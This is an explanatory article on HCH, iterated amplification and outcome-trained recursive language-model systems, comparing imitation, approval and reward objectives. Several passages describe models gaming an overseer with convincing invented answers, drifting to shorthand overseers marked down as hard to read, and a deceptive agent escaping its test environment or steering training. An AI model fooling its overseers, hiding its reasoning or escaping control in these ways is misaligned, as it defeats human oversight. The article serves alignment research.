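# Outcome reinforcement learning of recursive language-model systems and the departure from imitative HCH

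## HCH, iterated amplification and models that call themselves

A recursive language-model system is a language model that can call copies of itself. When a task is too large for one pass, the model writes smaller tasks, gives each to a new copy that sees only that task, and builds its answer from what the copies return. Since 2025 researchers have built such systems mainly to get around the limit on how much text a model can read at once. They have also begun to train these systems by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in runs that ended in a correct answer.

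The idea of a tree of helpers predates recursive language-model systems. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary tree of people called HCH, and he and others later proposed iterated amplification, a method for training a model to behave like it. They cared about safety as much as ability, since a tree in which every step was one a human would take looked easier to trust than a single model trained on results. The new systems keep the tree but train it with reinforcement learning on outcomes.

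### A tree of people

Suppose a shop's payment service fails one night, and an engineer wants to find the first cause in a log of some 400,000 lines, or 40 million characters, in which dozens of programs have recorded what they did and when. An inconspicuous line from 01:12, hours before the failure, records that a cleanup job skipped its run. The disk then slowly filled up, which eventually made payments time out and the database refuse connections. The last few hundred lines of the log contain many of these later errors. This case is invented, but *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives finding a failure's cause in a very long log as an example of what long-text reasoning is for.

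Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a person, Hugh, who answers a question with the help of a question-answering machine. Christiano defines the machine as one that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults another Hugh, who can consult another. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

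In the log case, the Hugh at the top asks three questions instead of reading the file himself: what went wrong between midnight and three o'clock, what went wrong between three and six, and what usually makes a database refuse connections. A second Hugh gets the first question and a way to look things up in the log. Three hours of log are still too much for him, so he asks about shorter stretches, and the Hughs below him divide the work further. A Hugh at the bottom reads 200 lines and answers that a cleanup job skipped its run at 01:12. The second Hugh learns from other answers that the disk began to fill soon afterwards, and he sends both facts up. The Hugh with the database question answers that a full disk is a common reason, and the top Hugh combines the answers. Together the Hughs have read the whole file, though none of them has read more than a few pages.

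Nobody can build HCH because it sets no limit on the number of Hughs. Christiano proposed it as his best precise definition at the time of a human's considered judgment on a question, and he admitted that it had many problems.

### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification replaces the copies of Hugh with copies of a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from an untrained model, M. A human takes a question, puts sub-questions to copies of M, reads the sub-answers and writes an answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) writes Amp(M) for the human with access to M. The next step is to train M on Amp(M)'s answers until M gives similar answers alone. The human then uses the improved M to answer new questions, and the loop repeats. In other versions, Amp(M) scores M's answers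 instead of giving answers for M to train on.

At the start, M's answers are noise, so the human works alone. The human might manage questions about 200 lines of the log, and M learns to answer those. With M's help, the human can then handle 2,000 lines by asking about ten stretches of 200, and M learns to answer questions about 2,000 lines directly. If nothing goes wrong, the fifth round covers two million lines, more than the log contains. Christiano and colleagues describe M as chasing a moving target, because each improvement in M also improves Amp(M). The human always works from excerpts, but in the 2018 design M processes the whole of a long document before answering questions about it.

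Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written procedure in place of the human. In one puzzle, the model is given a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another, and must find where the item *x* ends up after *k* applications. For an even *k*, the procedure splits this into finding where *x* is after *k*/2 applications and then where that item goes after another *k*/2. M learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the procedure, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised training took tens of millions of examples. M needed so few queries because a second model learned to predict the procedure's choices and stood in for it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles with a ready-made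 procedure cannot show whether people can split up real problems.

In this method, the tree exists only during M's training. Each round splits questions just one level deep, and the trained M answers in one step, possibly in a way quite unlike the human's.

### Why perfect imitation leads to HCH

Write M₀ for the untrained model and suppose that every round of training succeeds completely, so that M₁ = Amp(M₀), M₂ = Amp(M₁) and so on. M₁ behaves like a human alone, since a useless helper adds nothing. M₂ behaves like a human who can consult humans, and Mₙ like a tree of humans *n* levels deep. Carried on without end, the process leads to a model that a further round would leave unchanged:

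M = Amp(M)

Repeatedly replacing M with Amp(M) on the right-hand side expands the equation into a human consulting a human consulting a human, and so on, which is HCH. Hubinger notes that this result requires infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

Real training stops well short of that. In the 2018 experiments, M was always a little less accurate than Amp(M), and mistakes at one level can cause mistakes at the level above, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers below it. If an answer needs ten sub-answers and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all ten are right about 90 per cent of the time. If each of the ten depends on ten equally reliable answers of its own, the chance that all ten are right falls to about 37 per cent, unless a human higher up notices a mistake.

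The definition of HCH also has a logical gap. Under Christiano's post, the user cousin_it objected that the process that defines HCH probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, a machine might reply to every question with a text so compelling that any human who reads it copies it out as his own answer. The human with the machine then gives that same text, so the machine has imitated him perfectly and the equation holds, although neither has answered the question. Building the tree from the bottom, as the loop does, avoids this solution in the ideal case, provided that the first model is useless rather than persuasive.

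### A model that calls itself

Every language model has a context window, the longest text it can process in one call. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a window of 272,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The log would be roughly ten million tokens long. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes keeping the long text outside the model.

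Their program opens a Python session and stores the log there as a variable. The first call to the model, the root, receives a short description of this variable that gives its length, its opening characters and how to access parts of it. The root replies with code. The program runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it prints, which the root uses to write more code.

With the log, the root might first print a few lines to find out the format. It might then write a loop that cuts the log into 100 pieces of 400,000 characters and calls a copy of the model on each, asking it to list unusual events and their times. The replies go into another variable, so they don't fill the root's context. The root can pass all hundred to one more copy, ask for the earliest event that would explain the rest, and perhaps send another copy back to the lines around 01:12. Once the root stores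 an answer in a variable named Final, the program stops and returns it. Because the calls are made inside ordinary code, a few lines can start thousands of them. Each call is a node in the execution tree, which is the record of the root, its child calls and any calls those make.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formalises the purest form of the scheme, in which a child starts with only the text of its subproblem and returns only its answer to the parent. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less active context than a standard model would. The existence of such decompositions doesn't guarantee that a model will find them or that a person would recognise them.

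Working systems are less neatly recursive. In the GPT-5 experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent the sub-calls to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, and in the standard setting those calls could not make further calls, so the recursion was only one level deep. The gains were still large on some tasks. On a test that requires comparing pairs of entries across a text of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, compared with 58 for the system with one level of sub-calls and 76 for the system with up to three. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, going from one level to three lowered the score on three tests out of four. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent coding errors, which spread to the sub-calls.

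The root decides how to divide the work. Its standing instructions suggest cutting the text into chunks and querying a model about each, but do not require this. Without an extra warning, Qwen3-Coder launched thousands of calls for basic tasks.

Such a system has the same tree structure as HCH, in which each node works on a smaller question in a fresh context and passes its answer up. It has no human at any node and no rule for how to split a question.

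### Learning from results

A capable model can act as the root from instructions alone, as GPT-5 did, but training can make it better at this. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the basis of modern reasoning models. With an outcome reward, which scores only the final result, the model attempts a task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

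Take four runs at the log question, with a reward of 1 for naming the 01:12 line and 0 for anything else. Gandhi and colleagues measure a run against the average score of the other runs in its group:

| Run | What the root did | Reward | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called a copy on every piece and compared the times | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
| 2 | Looked only at the end of the log and named the database | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
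| 3 | Called a copy on every piece and picked the most frequent error | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | Searched for the word "skipped" and called one copy on the first hit | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

The difference, or advantage, sets the size and direction of the change. A language model produces a run one token at a time, and each token has some probability. Training raises the probability of the tokens in runs 1 and 4 and lowers the probability of those in runs 2 and 3. In symbols, the update follows the sum over runs of A · ∇ log π(τ), where A is the advantage, π(τ) is the probability that the current model gives to run τ, and ∇ gives the direction to move the model's parameters to raise that probability. Sensible steps in failed runs become less likely and pointless steps in successful runs become more likely, but these errors tend to cancel over many tasks. If all four runs get the same score, every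 difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The reward gives runs 1 and 4 the same credit, even though one went through the whole log and the other took a shortcut that happened to work on this log and might fail on the next. No human has specified how either run should have proceeded.

Zhang and colleagues included a small trial of such training. They trained a four-billion-parameter model as the root, with four runs per task, to count and reproduce passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its scores also rose on texts of up to a million tokens. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, extended the test to six kinds of task, with test texts two to 64 times as long as the training texts. They found that the system readily learns workable decompositions, even though they trained only on what the root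 wrote.

Christiano and colleagues put a human in the loop because they had in mind questions with no external measure of a good answer, such as which of two transit designs a city should prefer. For those questions, how the human splits the question and weighs the sub-answers determines whether an answer is good. They remarked in an appendix that with an external measure, nobody would need a human to propose the decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. The log example has an external measure, since the engineer can rerun the night with the cleanup job switched on and see whether the failure goes away. Outcome training is such a search, and it leaves out the human steps on which the case for amplification rested. What reasons remain for trusting the tree when success replaces those steps as the training signal?

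## Imitation, approval and outcome reward as training targets

Researchers can train a model to answer as a human with helpers would, to give answers that such a human would rate highly, or to get tasks right. These targets can produce similar models at first and very different ones after long training, so the reasons for trusting a tree of model calls depend on the target used to train the model.

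### The objectives and their limits

Let q be a question from the training set and a an answer to it. Write π(a | q) for the probability that the model M gives answer a to question q, and E for an average over many questions and answers. The objectives are:

Imitation: maximise E[log π(a | q)], where Amp(M) writes a.

Approval: maximise E[R(q, a)], where M writes a.

Outcome: maximise E[S(q, τ)], where M produces the run τ.

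R(q, a) is the rating, say between 0 and 1, that Amp(M) (the human with access to M) gives to answer a. The run τ contains everything the root and its children write. The outcome reward S is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, whatever else τ contains.

Imitation differs from approval and outcome reward mainly in which system generates the answers. In imitation, Amp(M) generates them and training only changes how probable each one is under M, so it never rewards an answer that Amp(M) would not give. Under approval and outcome reward, M generates the answers and training reinforces those that score well, including any that no human with helpers would have written.

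With unlimited data and capacity, a round of imitation ends with M giving each answer exactly as often as Amp(M) does, because the average log-probability that M assigns to Amp(M)'s answers is highest when the two sets of probabilities match. If M gave zero probability to an answer that Amp(M) sometimes gives, this average would fall to minus infinity. Repeated rounds of imitation lead to HCH.

A round of approval training ends with M always giving the answer that Amp(M) rates highest, even if Amp(M) would rarely think of it. In Hubinger's analysis of repeated rounds, the newest model maximises the approval of a human who consults an older model, which in turn learned to maximise the approval of a human consulting a still older one, and so on. The resulting tree has a trained model between each human and the next, whereas HCH consists only of humans. A guarantee about the tree would have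 to cover all of those models. Approval training does lead back to HCH if the human decides what he would have answered before seeing M's answer and rates M only on how close it came, because M's best answer is then the human's own.

Outcome training ends with a policy whose success rate no other policy can beat. The standard lies outside the model, so it does not change as M improves, and no rounds are needed. When several policies succeed equally often, the objective does not favor any of them, and which one training reaches depends on the starting model and chance. The wording of a root's requests to its children may be one of the things the objective leaves undetermined.

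### Three plans for the log

The same formulas apply when *a* is a root's plan for dividing up a task. Suppose the root can handle the 400,000-line log in three ways. All the numbers here are invented.

| Plan | How often a human chooses it | Overseer's rating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks: one child for each chunk of the log | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Keywords: a search without any children | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
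| Shorthand: children receive terse codes that people practically never write | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

A model trained by imitation uses the three plans 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.78 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 58.6 per cent of runs. A model trained on approval always uses chunks, the only plan rated 0.9, and succeeds in 60 per cent of runs. A model trained on outcomes always uses the shorthand, which the overseer rates at 0.2, and succeeds in 90 per cent of runs.

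The model has to try the shorthand before outcome training can reinforce it. If training starts from the imitating model and samples four runs per task, about 8 per cent of these groups of four will contain a shorthand run, so the model will almost certainly try it within a hundred groups. If the shorthand's probability had been exactly zero at the start, reward could not have raised it, and the model would have settled on chunks.

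The early part of such training is misleading because the model at first uses chunks, the most common human plan, even more often than before. On average, an update favours plans that do better than the model's current average, which starts at 0.586. Chunks score slightly higher, at 0.60, so they gain at first, mostly at the expense of keywords. They start to lose share to the shorthand only when the average passes 0.60.

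The example depends on an overseer who marks down messages that are hard to read. An overseer who looked only at success rates would rate the shorthand highest, so approval and outcome training would both lead to it. Hubinger notes that people often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with one. An approval-trained model might therefore find good ideas that no human would have had, but it might also find bad ones that sound convincing and take a long time to fail.

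### Reinforcement learning with an overseer

The update described earlier strengthens runs with above-average scores, whatever the score measures. If the log example is scored by ratings instead of success, the imitating model averages 0.806. Only chunks score higher, so the same algorithm that led to the shorthand now leads to chunks. The fact that a developer used reinforcement learning is therefore very weak evidence of which plan the model will end up with.

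The AI safety researcher William Saunders, writing under the forum name William_S (2019), tried to work out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* what such an algorithm would do inside amplification. He usually thought of amplification as imitation throughout, but Paul Christiano had also described a version that uses reinforcement learning to maximise the amplified overseer's approval.

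He illustrated the difficulty with an Atari game in which an overseer can say how good an action is, and a model learns by reinforcement to pick the actions the overseer likes. It isn't obvious why a better player should make a better judge, and if it didn't, the improvement would stop after one round. He answered that judging an action involves smaller questions, such as which facts about its consequences would be most useful to know. Reinforcement learning can improve the answers to those questions too, which gives the overseer better information for the next judgment.

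William_S then compared two ways of updating M. In the first, which he called imitation, the system samples many answers, has Amp(M) rate each, and trains M to give the highest-rated one. In the second, reinforcement learning, M gives an answer and the update multiplies ∇ log π for that answer by its rating. He claimed that with a perfect training step and infinite computation, both end with the answer that Amp(M) rates highest, so reinforcement learning would not radically change what amplification does. In practice, he expected imitation to be less surprising because it would use only processes that humans had demonstrated.

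Wei Dai, a regular commenter on the forum, questioned why an imitator would look for the highest-rated answer. He argued that if Amp(M) searches only a few options because a wider search might be unsafe, a model that imitates it should stop there too. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed. He said that both updates were reinforcement learning and that the supposed imitation was a random search followed by a training step. Imitation would mean collecting Amp(M)'s own answers to many questions and training M on those. The log example supports Shah's point, since William_S's first update would rate the three plans and train M on chunks every time, whereas Shah's version would reproduce the 78, 20 and 2 per cent split.

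William_S answered that he had in mind a human who is free to do anything, including search every possible output for the one with the best rating. A faithful copy of that human would also search, so imitation prevents such maximising only if the people being imitated refrain from it. He thought it might be hard to instruct them to search less without making the system less capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe, limited search would look like.

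Shah was also puzzled by the use of reinforcement learning, which usually deals with long sequences of actions where it is hard to tell which action earned the reward, because here the overseer rates a single answer. Christiano replied that reinforcement learning was the training method he usually had in mind for amplification, and that it is still needed because a model produces an answer one word at a time. Shah took this to mean that the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action adds a word, and only the last word earns a reward, equal to the overseer's rating. When some of those actions are calls to child models, the reward also has to be spread over a tree of calls.

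Christiano added that reinforcement learning can even be used for imitation, if a system first infers a reward from human behaviour and then maximises it. The reward has to be chosen carefully, however. If M earned 1 whenever its plan matched the one a human happened to pick, chunks would earn 0.78 on average, more than any other plan, so M would always use chunks and fail to reproduce the variety of human choices. With a suitable reward, an RL algorithm can pursue any of the three objectives, and the result depends on where the reward comes from.

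In a later comment, Wei Dai raised a separate danger of using an overseer's rating as the reward. If some answers fool Amp(M) into a high rating, long training will sooner or later sample one of them and make it more likely. In the log example, a plan might skip the log and return a confident, invented explanation. This plan almost never finds the cause, but the overseer mistakenly rates it 0.95. A human would use it one time in 10,000, and so would an imitating model, but an approval-trained model would eventually use it every time. Outcome reward would eliminate the plan if the check on the final answer was sound, but a flawed check could be fooled in the same way as a flawed overseer.

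Wei Dai suggested quantilisation, choosing at random among fairly good options instead of always taking the best. If M drew from the top tenth of human plans, ranked by rating, it would return the invented explanation one time in a thousand. William_S thought the problem affected imitation too, presumably because the imitated human may be running the same kind of search. As he understood it, the plan was to make the overseer hard to fool. The overseer might use more computation on each new answer as the number of answers grows, or reject many good answers to avoid a few bad ones. He said both hopes still had "IOU status".

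His post also raised an early concern about drift. He saw an advantage in reinforcement learning because it could teach a system to decompose problems better than the original humans. But after many updates, the system might behave very differently from those humans, so he advised care about how far a learned policy moves from the demonstrations. He was most optimistic about systems trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, but still found pure imitation useful for reasoning about alignment.

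### Two ways of mixing imitation with reward

Hubinger examines two such combinations in detail. As an extra safety measure, both use Amp(M) to search for inputs that would make a model behave catastrophically, and training makes such behaviour less likely.

In amplification with an auxiliary RL objective, M learns to imitate Amp(M) and also receives a reward based on how well the human performs some task with M's help. In the log case, M would learn to answer the engineer's sub-questions as Amp(M) would, and its answers would also become more likely whenever the engineer then named the right line. The human stays at the top, and M's reward depends only on what he does with its answers.

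The result depends on how the balance between the signals changes during training. If the weight on reward gradually falls to zero, imitation determines the final model and the ideal limit is HCH again. If the weight on imitation falls to zero instead, the limit is whatever behaviour does best in the task. Hubinger expects developers would usually want to end on imitation, because HCH is much easier to understand than the end point of reinforcement learning. They could also maximise reward while keeping M within a fixed distance of HCH, much as a penalty for leaving the imitated policy can hold a model between that policy and the one that maximises reward.

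Whether a limited distance keeps M safe depends on how distance is measured and on how well HCH tolerates small changes. A measure based on the wording of messages would place the shorthand plan far from anything a human would do, but one based only on which parts of the log each child reads might not distinguish it from chunks.

A final phase of imitation training can undo what the model learned from reward. In the log example, it would cut use of the shorthand from nearly all runs back to 2 per cent, and the success rate would return to 58.6 per cent. Hubinger says that the reward phase helps only if success at the task correlates closely with good imitation of HCH. He suggests that this might hold for language modelling and the debate game, in which models argue before a human judge.

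Hubinger also sees effects on how M works internally. To earn reward, M has to present information in a form humans can use, which could make it more transparent. But it is also learning to change what humans do, which could encourage it to deceive them. Any reward for later results also pushes M away from myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard for that output, not by its consequences. Hubinger counts this as a real loss because he hopes overseers could check a model for myopia more easily than for deception.

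Amplification alongside RL uses separate models for reward learning and imitation. An agent learns to earn reward in the task while Amp(M) monitors it for dangerous behaviour. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human what he needs to predict the agent's actions and their results. At the end, the developers discard the agent and use only M. If the agent had discovered the shorthand, M would have to explain the codes well enough for the engineer to predict which ones the agent would send, so the discovery would reach the final system only in a form that a human can follow.

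According to Hubinger, this protects the end result better. M's extra task is pure prediction, which is compatible with myopia, although a model that predicts a far-sighted agent may be hard to keep short-sighted. Even if the prediction task continues to the end, M can still have HCH as its limit, provided HCH can predict the agent and the task. The danger moves to the training period, when a capable and deceptive agent could act to influence what M learns, or break out of its test environment before anyone discards it. The developers also have to pay for training two models.

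### What recursive systems imitate today

Recursive language-model systems do learn by imitation, but the traces they imitate come from programs and other models. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* trains small models, with about 10.65 million parameters, to predict the next token in traces of worked expressions. These traces already contain the decomposition, so training doesn't have to discover one.

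Zhang and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher for RLM-Qwen3-8B, which they describe as the first natively recursive language model. They ran the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder as the root on 750 long-text tasks, three times each, with Qwen3-8B answering the sub-calls. They dropped runs that scored exactly zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 of the 2,250. Each root turn became a training example, in which the input was everything up to that point and the target was the root's next output. They used a script to correct common mistakes before training, since 16 per cent of the turns misused the command for giving a final answer.

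Training Qwen3-8B on these examples took 48 hours of computing on H100 chips. The trained model beat the original Qwen3-8B, run in the same recursive setup, by a median of 28.3 per cent on four kinds of task unrelated to the training tasks, and it was more than three times as fast. Zhang and colleagues trained only the root's behaviour because they reasoned that a child call is much like an ordinary request to a language model, and that the hard part is learning when and how to make one.

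This is imitation in the sense of the first formula, except that the answers came from Qwen3-Coder, a bigger model, instead of a human who consults M. More training of this kind would therefore lead towards Qwen3-Coder's habits and not towards HCH. Any resemblance between those habits and human ones depends on how Qwen3-Coder was made.

Selecting runs by score also introduces some outcome reward. Suppose a developer records plans for the log task at the human frequencies and keeps only the successful runs. The three plans then make up about 80, 17 and 3 per cent of the remaining runs, with the shorthand up from 2 to 3 per cent. If the developer trains a model on those runs, collects new runs from that model and filters again, the shorthand overtakes chunks in the tenth round and makes up 59 per cent of runs. Filtered imitation becomes a slow form of outcome training if it is repeated often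 enough. RLM-Qwen3-8B went through a single round with a lenient filter, so filtering can't have moved it far.

A 2026 revision of the same paper also reports the small reinforcement learning trial described earlier, in which the model copied no traces. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger-scale training should ideally use runs that the model produces as it learns.

A November 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues allows a more direct comparison of the two methods. They wanted a model that would do well on eight difficult sets of long tasks. For each set, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate sample tasks and a few earlier runs, and asked it to find a program that would solve such tasks. Opus 5.5 then built synthetic tasks with different content that the same program would solve. A recursive system worked through these tasks with the program as a hint, and in some cases received ready-made answers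 in place of real sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues selected runs using the task's own score and an assessment by GPT-5-mini. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B with supervised learning on 8,015 of these root runs and 1,465 runs by child calls to produce RLM-27B.

They also trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on the same synthetic tasks, without the hints:

| Model | Average score | Runs with at least one sub-call | Turns per run |
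|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 46.1 | 43.2% | 18.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 45.2% | 16.1 |
| RLM-27B, after imitation | 58.5 | 97.4% | 6.5 |

The imitating model delegates in nearly every run because the traces it copied almost always include delegation. The reward-trained model improved while delegating barely more often than before. It scored higher than RLM-27B on four of the eight sets but much lower on three others. Only the imitating model benefited from the programs that Opus 5.5 had found, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. It does show that models trained on the same tasks can delegate very differently depending on whether they copy solutions or look for their own.

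Zhang and colleagues then taught recursion itself by imitation. They chained four tasks together so that each correct answer unlocked the next task, and wrote synthetic traces in which the root solves one task and hands the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system. Before this training, RLM-27B completed 55.2 per cent of the chains. A hint to use recursion lowered the figure to 47.2 per cent, while training on the traces raised it to 77.5 per cent. Training the original Qwen3.8-27B on the same traces lowered its figure from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent, apparently because it couldn't reliably solve the individual tasks in the chain.

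The researchers came up with the idea of solving one task and passing on the rest, so in a sense the model did copy a human plan. But they chose that plan to suit a test they had designed themselves. Imitative amplification would need records of how people divide up problems that have no such obvious pattern, and neither training effort collected any.

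## The safety argument for amplification and its premises

Christiano's safety argument for putting people in the tree is separate from how well the tree performs. People rarely take steps that lead to catastrophe, so a system that takes only steps a person would take or endorse should rarely do so either. He developed the argument in pieces from 2014 onwards, and it depends on five premises.

### From one overseer to a tree

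In *Approval directed agents* (2014), an essay hosted on Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI system called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option after a few hours' thought, then takes the option with the highest estimate. A goal-directed system would instead choose the action with the best expected results, whatever Hugh thought of it.

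Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage in such a system. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, and people soon notice. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because a correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Arthur also chooses each action only by that action's rating, so it gains nothing from manipulating Hugh into giving better ratings later.

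The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits Arthur's performance. Christiano suggested several ways to make Hugh stronger. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so the Hugh in its predictions can have assistants, fast computers and hours for every small decision. In chess, Hugh could rate Arthur's choices of which lines of play to examine as well as its final move. Arthur could also help the real Hugh oversee a more capable successor, which is an early form of iterated amplification.

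The appeal is even simpler for a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. In *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano writes that such a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plan to take over the world unless its user would.

Imitation and approval give two versions of one argument, with the same premises:

- P1: Each node does what a thoughtful human with the same help would do or endorse.
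- P2: The overseer is at least as able as the model it trains.
- P3: No search for results takes place except what the humans knowingly ask for.
- P4: Acceptable steps add up to an acceptable whole.
- P5: Training produces a model that really pursues the target.

P1, P3 and P4 describe a tree that people could trust. P2 ensures that the tree can keep training a model that improves every round. P5 matters because developers would deploy the trained model, not the tree.

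### P1: a thoughtful human at every node

People behave well mostly in familiar situations, and working as one node in a vast tree is unfamiliar. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that proposes running many fast imitations of people, shared the concern that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Imitations of humans would have the same fault.

Christiano saw a form of this problem in his own proposal. He wrote that a person who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. His answer was to have each person work for only a few hours under normal conditions, which won't change their values or beliefs very much. A tree of people working this way can still do a great deal of thinking, because each person only has to do a small part of it.

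In the approval version, the human also has to rate actions well, which is harder than it sounds. In Christiano's example from the 2014 essay, Arthur is deciding whether to cross a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a crossing that ends in a collapse and 0.995 for waiting, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Hugh wants the same thing in both cases, but Arthur takes the risk when the ratings don't reflect how bad a mistake would be.

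### P2: an overseer who keeps ahead of the model

An overseer less able than the model has little to teach it and may not notice its errors. Amplification lets the human work with copies of the model. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies to perform better than a single copy. They point out that teams of people often outperform individuals. Copies of the model should be easier to manage than a team of people, since they have no rival interests and can work one after another.

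The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, and they say that even a 10 per cent improvement would give a useful training signal. But the improvement has to more than make up for whatever M fails to learn from its overseer. If every round made the system 10 per cent better and M learned everything its overseer could do, 25 rounds would make it almost eleven times as good. If M fell 10 per cent short of its overseer each time, it would end every round with 0.9 × 1.1 = 99 per cent of its previous ability and slowly get worse.

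It is unclear how much the people in an HCH tree could achieve by coordinating. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people doing some three million years of work, but it might still fail because nobody in it has time to learn what the others have worked out.

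Christiano also worried about overseers that are too able. By one participant's account of emails between him, Hubinger and William Saunders, he saw a big problem for imitation once the overseer grew beyond what M had the capacity to learn. *Against mimicry* contains a simple example of how imitation fails when the imitator can't keep up. A human trains a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can fail exactly as the human does. Under the imitation objective, the robot's training maximises

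0.95 · log π(fast success) + 0.05 · log π(failure)

The probability of a fast success stays near zero whatever the robot learns, so training can improve only the term for failure, and it does that best by making the robot fail every time. The human wants the robot to succeed, even slowly, but slow success gets no credit because the human never succeeds slowly. A model that imitates a much stronger Amp(M) could have the same problem. It might copy the overseer's occasional "I don't know" because it can't reproduce the long analyses in the overseer's other answers.

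*Just Imitate Humans?* answers that, with enough data, a good predictor learns to do everything a human does that it is able to learn. It argues that wanting the robot to solve the task in some other way is simply wishing for a safe general AI. This doesn't help the slow robot, which can never learn the fast method.

Christiano's own remedy, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, was for the human to adapt. Hugh always does the task, but he tries to make his work look like Arthur's, while Arthur tries to make his look like Hugh's. A second AI system, Eva, looks at both results and guesses which is whose. Arthur scores 1 if Eva is wrong and −1 if Eva is right. In the blocks example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then copy him. The method works only where their abilities overlap, so it can't teach Arthur to move at all if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl.

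In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano suggests that researchers already do something similar informally, since they tend to demonstrate tasks that current systems can manage, in ways those systems can copy. Another participant in the emails proposed that a strong overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and return to simpler ones whenever M stopped learning. All of these remedies limit the system to what M can copy.

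### P3: where the search happens

In this argument, search means trying many options and keeping the one that scores best. It can find solutions that nobody had thought of, including some that exploit a mistake in the scoring. P3 allows people in the tree to search, as long as they choose to and know what they are looking for.

This premise is more plausible for imitative amplification, because training only moves M towards answers that Amp(M) already gives. The ideal limit is HCH, and developers can decide what the humans in HCH do. Hubinger concludes that developers should be able to ensure that all the optimisation, or push towards results, comes from those humans.

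The difficulty is that the humans may have to solve hard problems by trial and error. Vaniver, another commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, described a Hugh who can't prove a conjecture but sees that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for a proof of each. The hard part is thinking of the right lemmas. If nobody can, the tree may have to try thousands of candidates and keep the ones that help. Hubinger notes that the tree would fall short if the problems required flashes of insight that it couldn't reproduce.

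Saunders's main reservation about imitation was that many problems may not be solvable without searching for the answer that gets the most approval, which would bring back the dangers imitation was meant to avoid. For example, he wasn't sure how a purely imitative system could find better ways to decompose problems than the ones people already use.

In approval-based amplification, training searches for answers that Amp(M) rates highly. P3 then holds only in a weaker sense: the humans know that M is optimized for their approval and can trust their ratings to stay reliable under that search. In 2014, Christiano recognized that a system could exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, and he proposed that Arthur's internal steps should depend on approval too. Arthur would perform a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of searching for errors in his ratings.

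A reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level. The usual answer is that Hugh should be smarter than whatever proposes the actions, which is what amplification is for. But even if he is, a long enough search will find his mistakes.

Defenders of approval argue that imitation would only postpone the problem, because a competitive system has to search for good actions when people use it, so overseers have to become hard to fool in any case. But it matters who does the searching, because a human overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to try and avoid the kinds likely to mislead him, while a training algorithm follows rules that its designer fixed in advance for every situation. Saunders suggested limits for the approval version, such as automatic checks that discard answers outside a class known to be safe, and a sceptical judge who rejects anything he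 doesn't understand.

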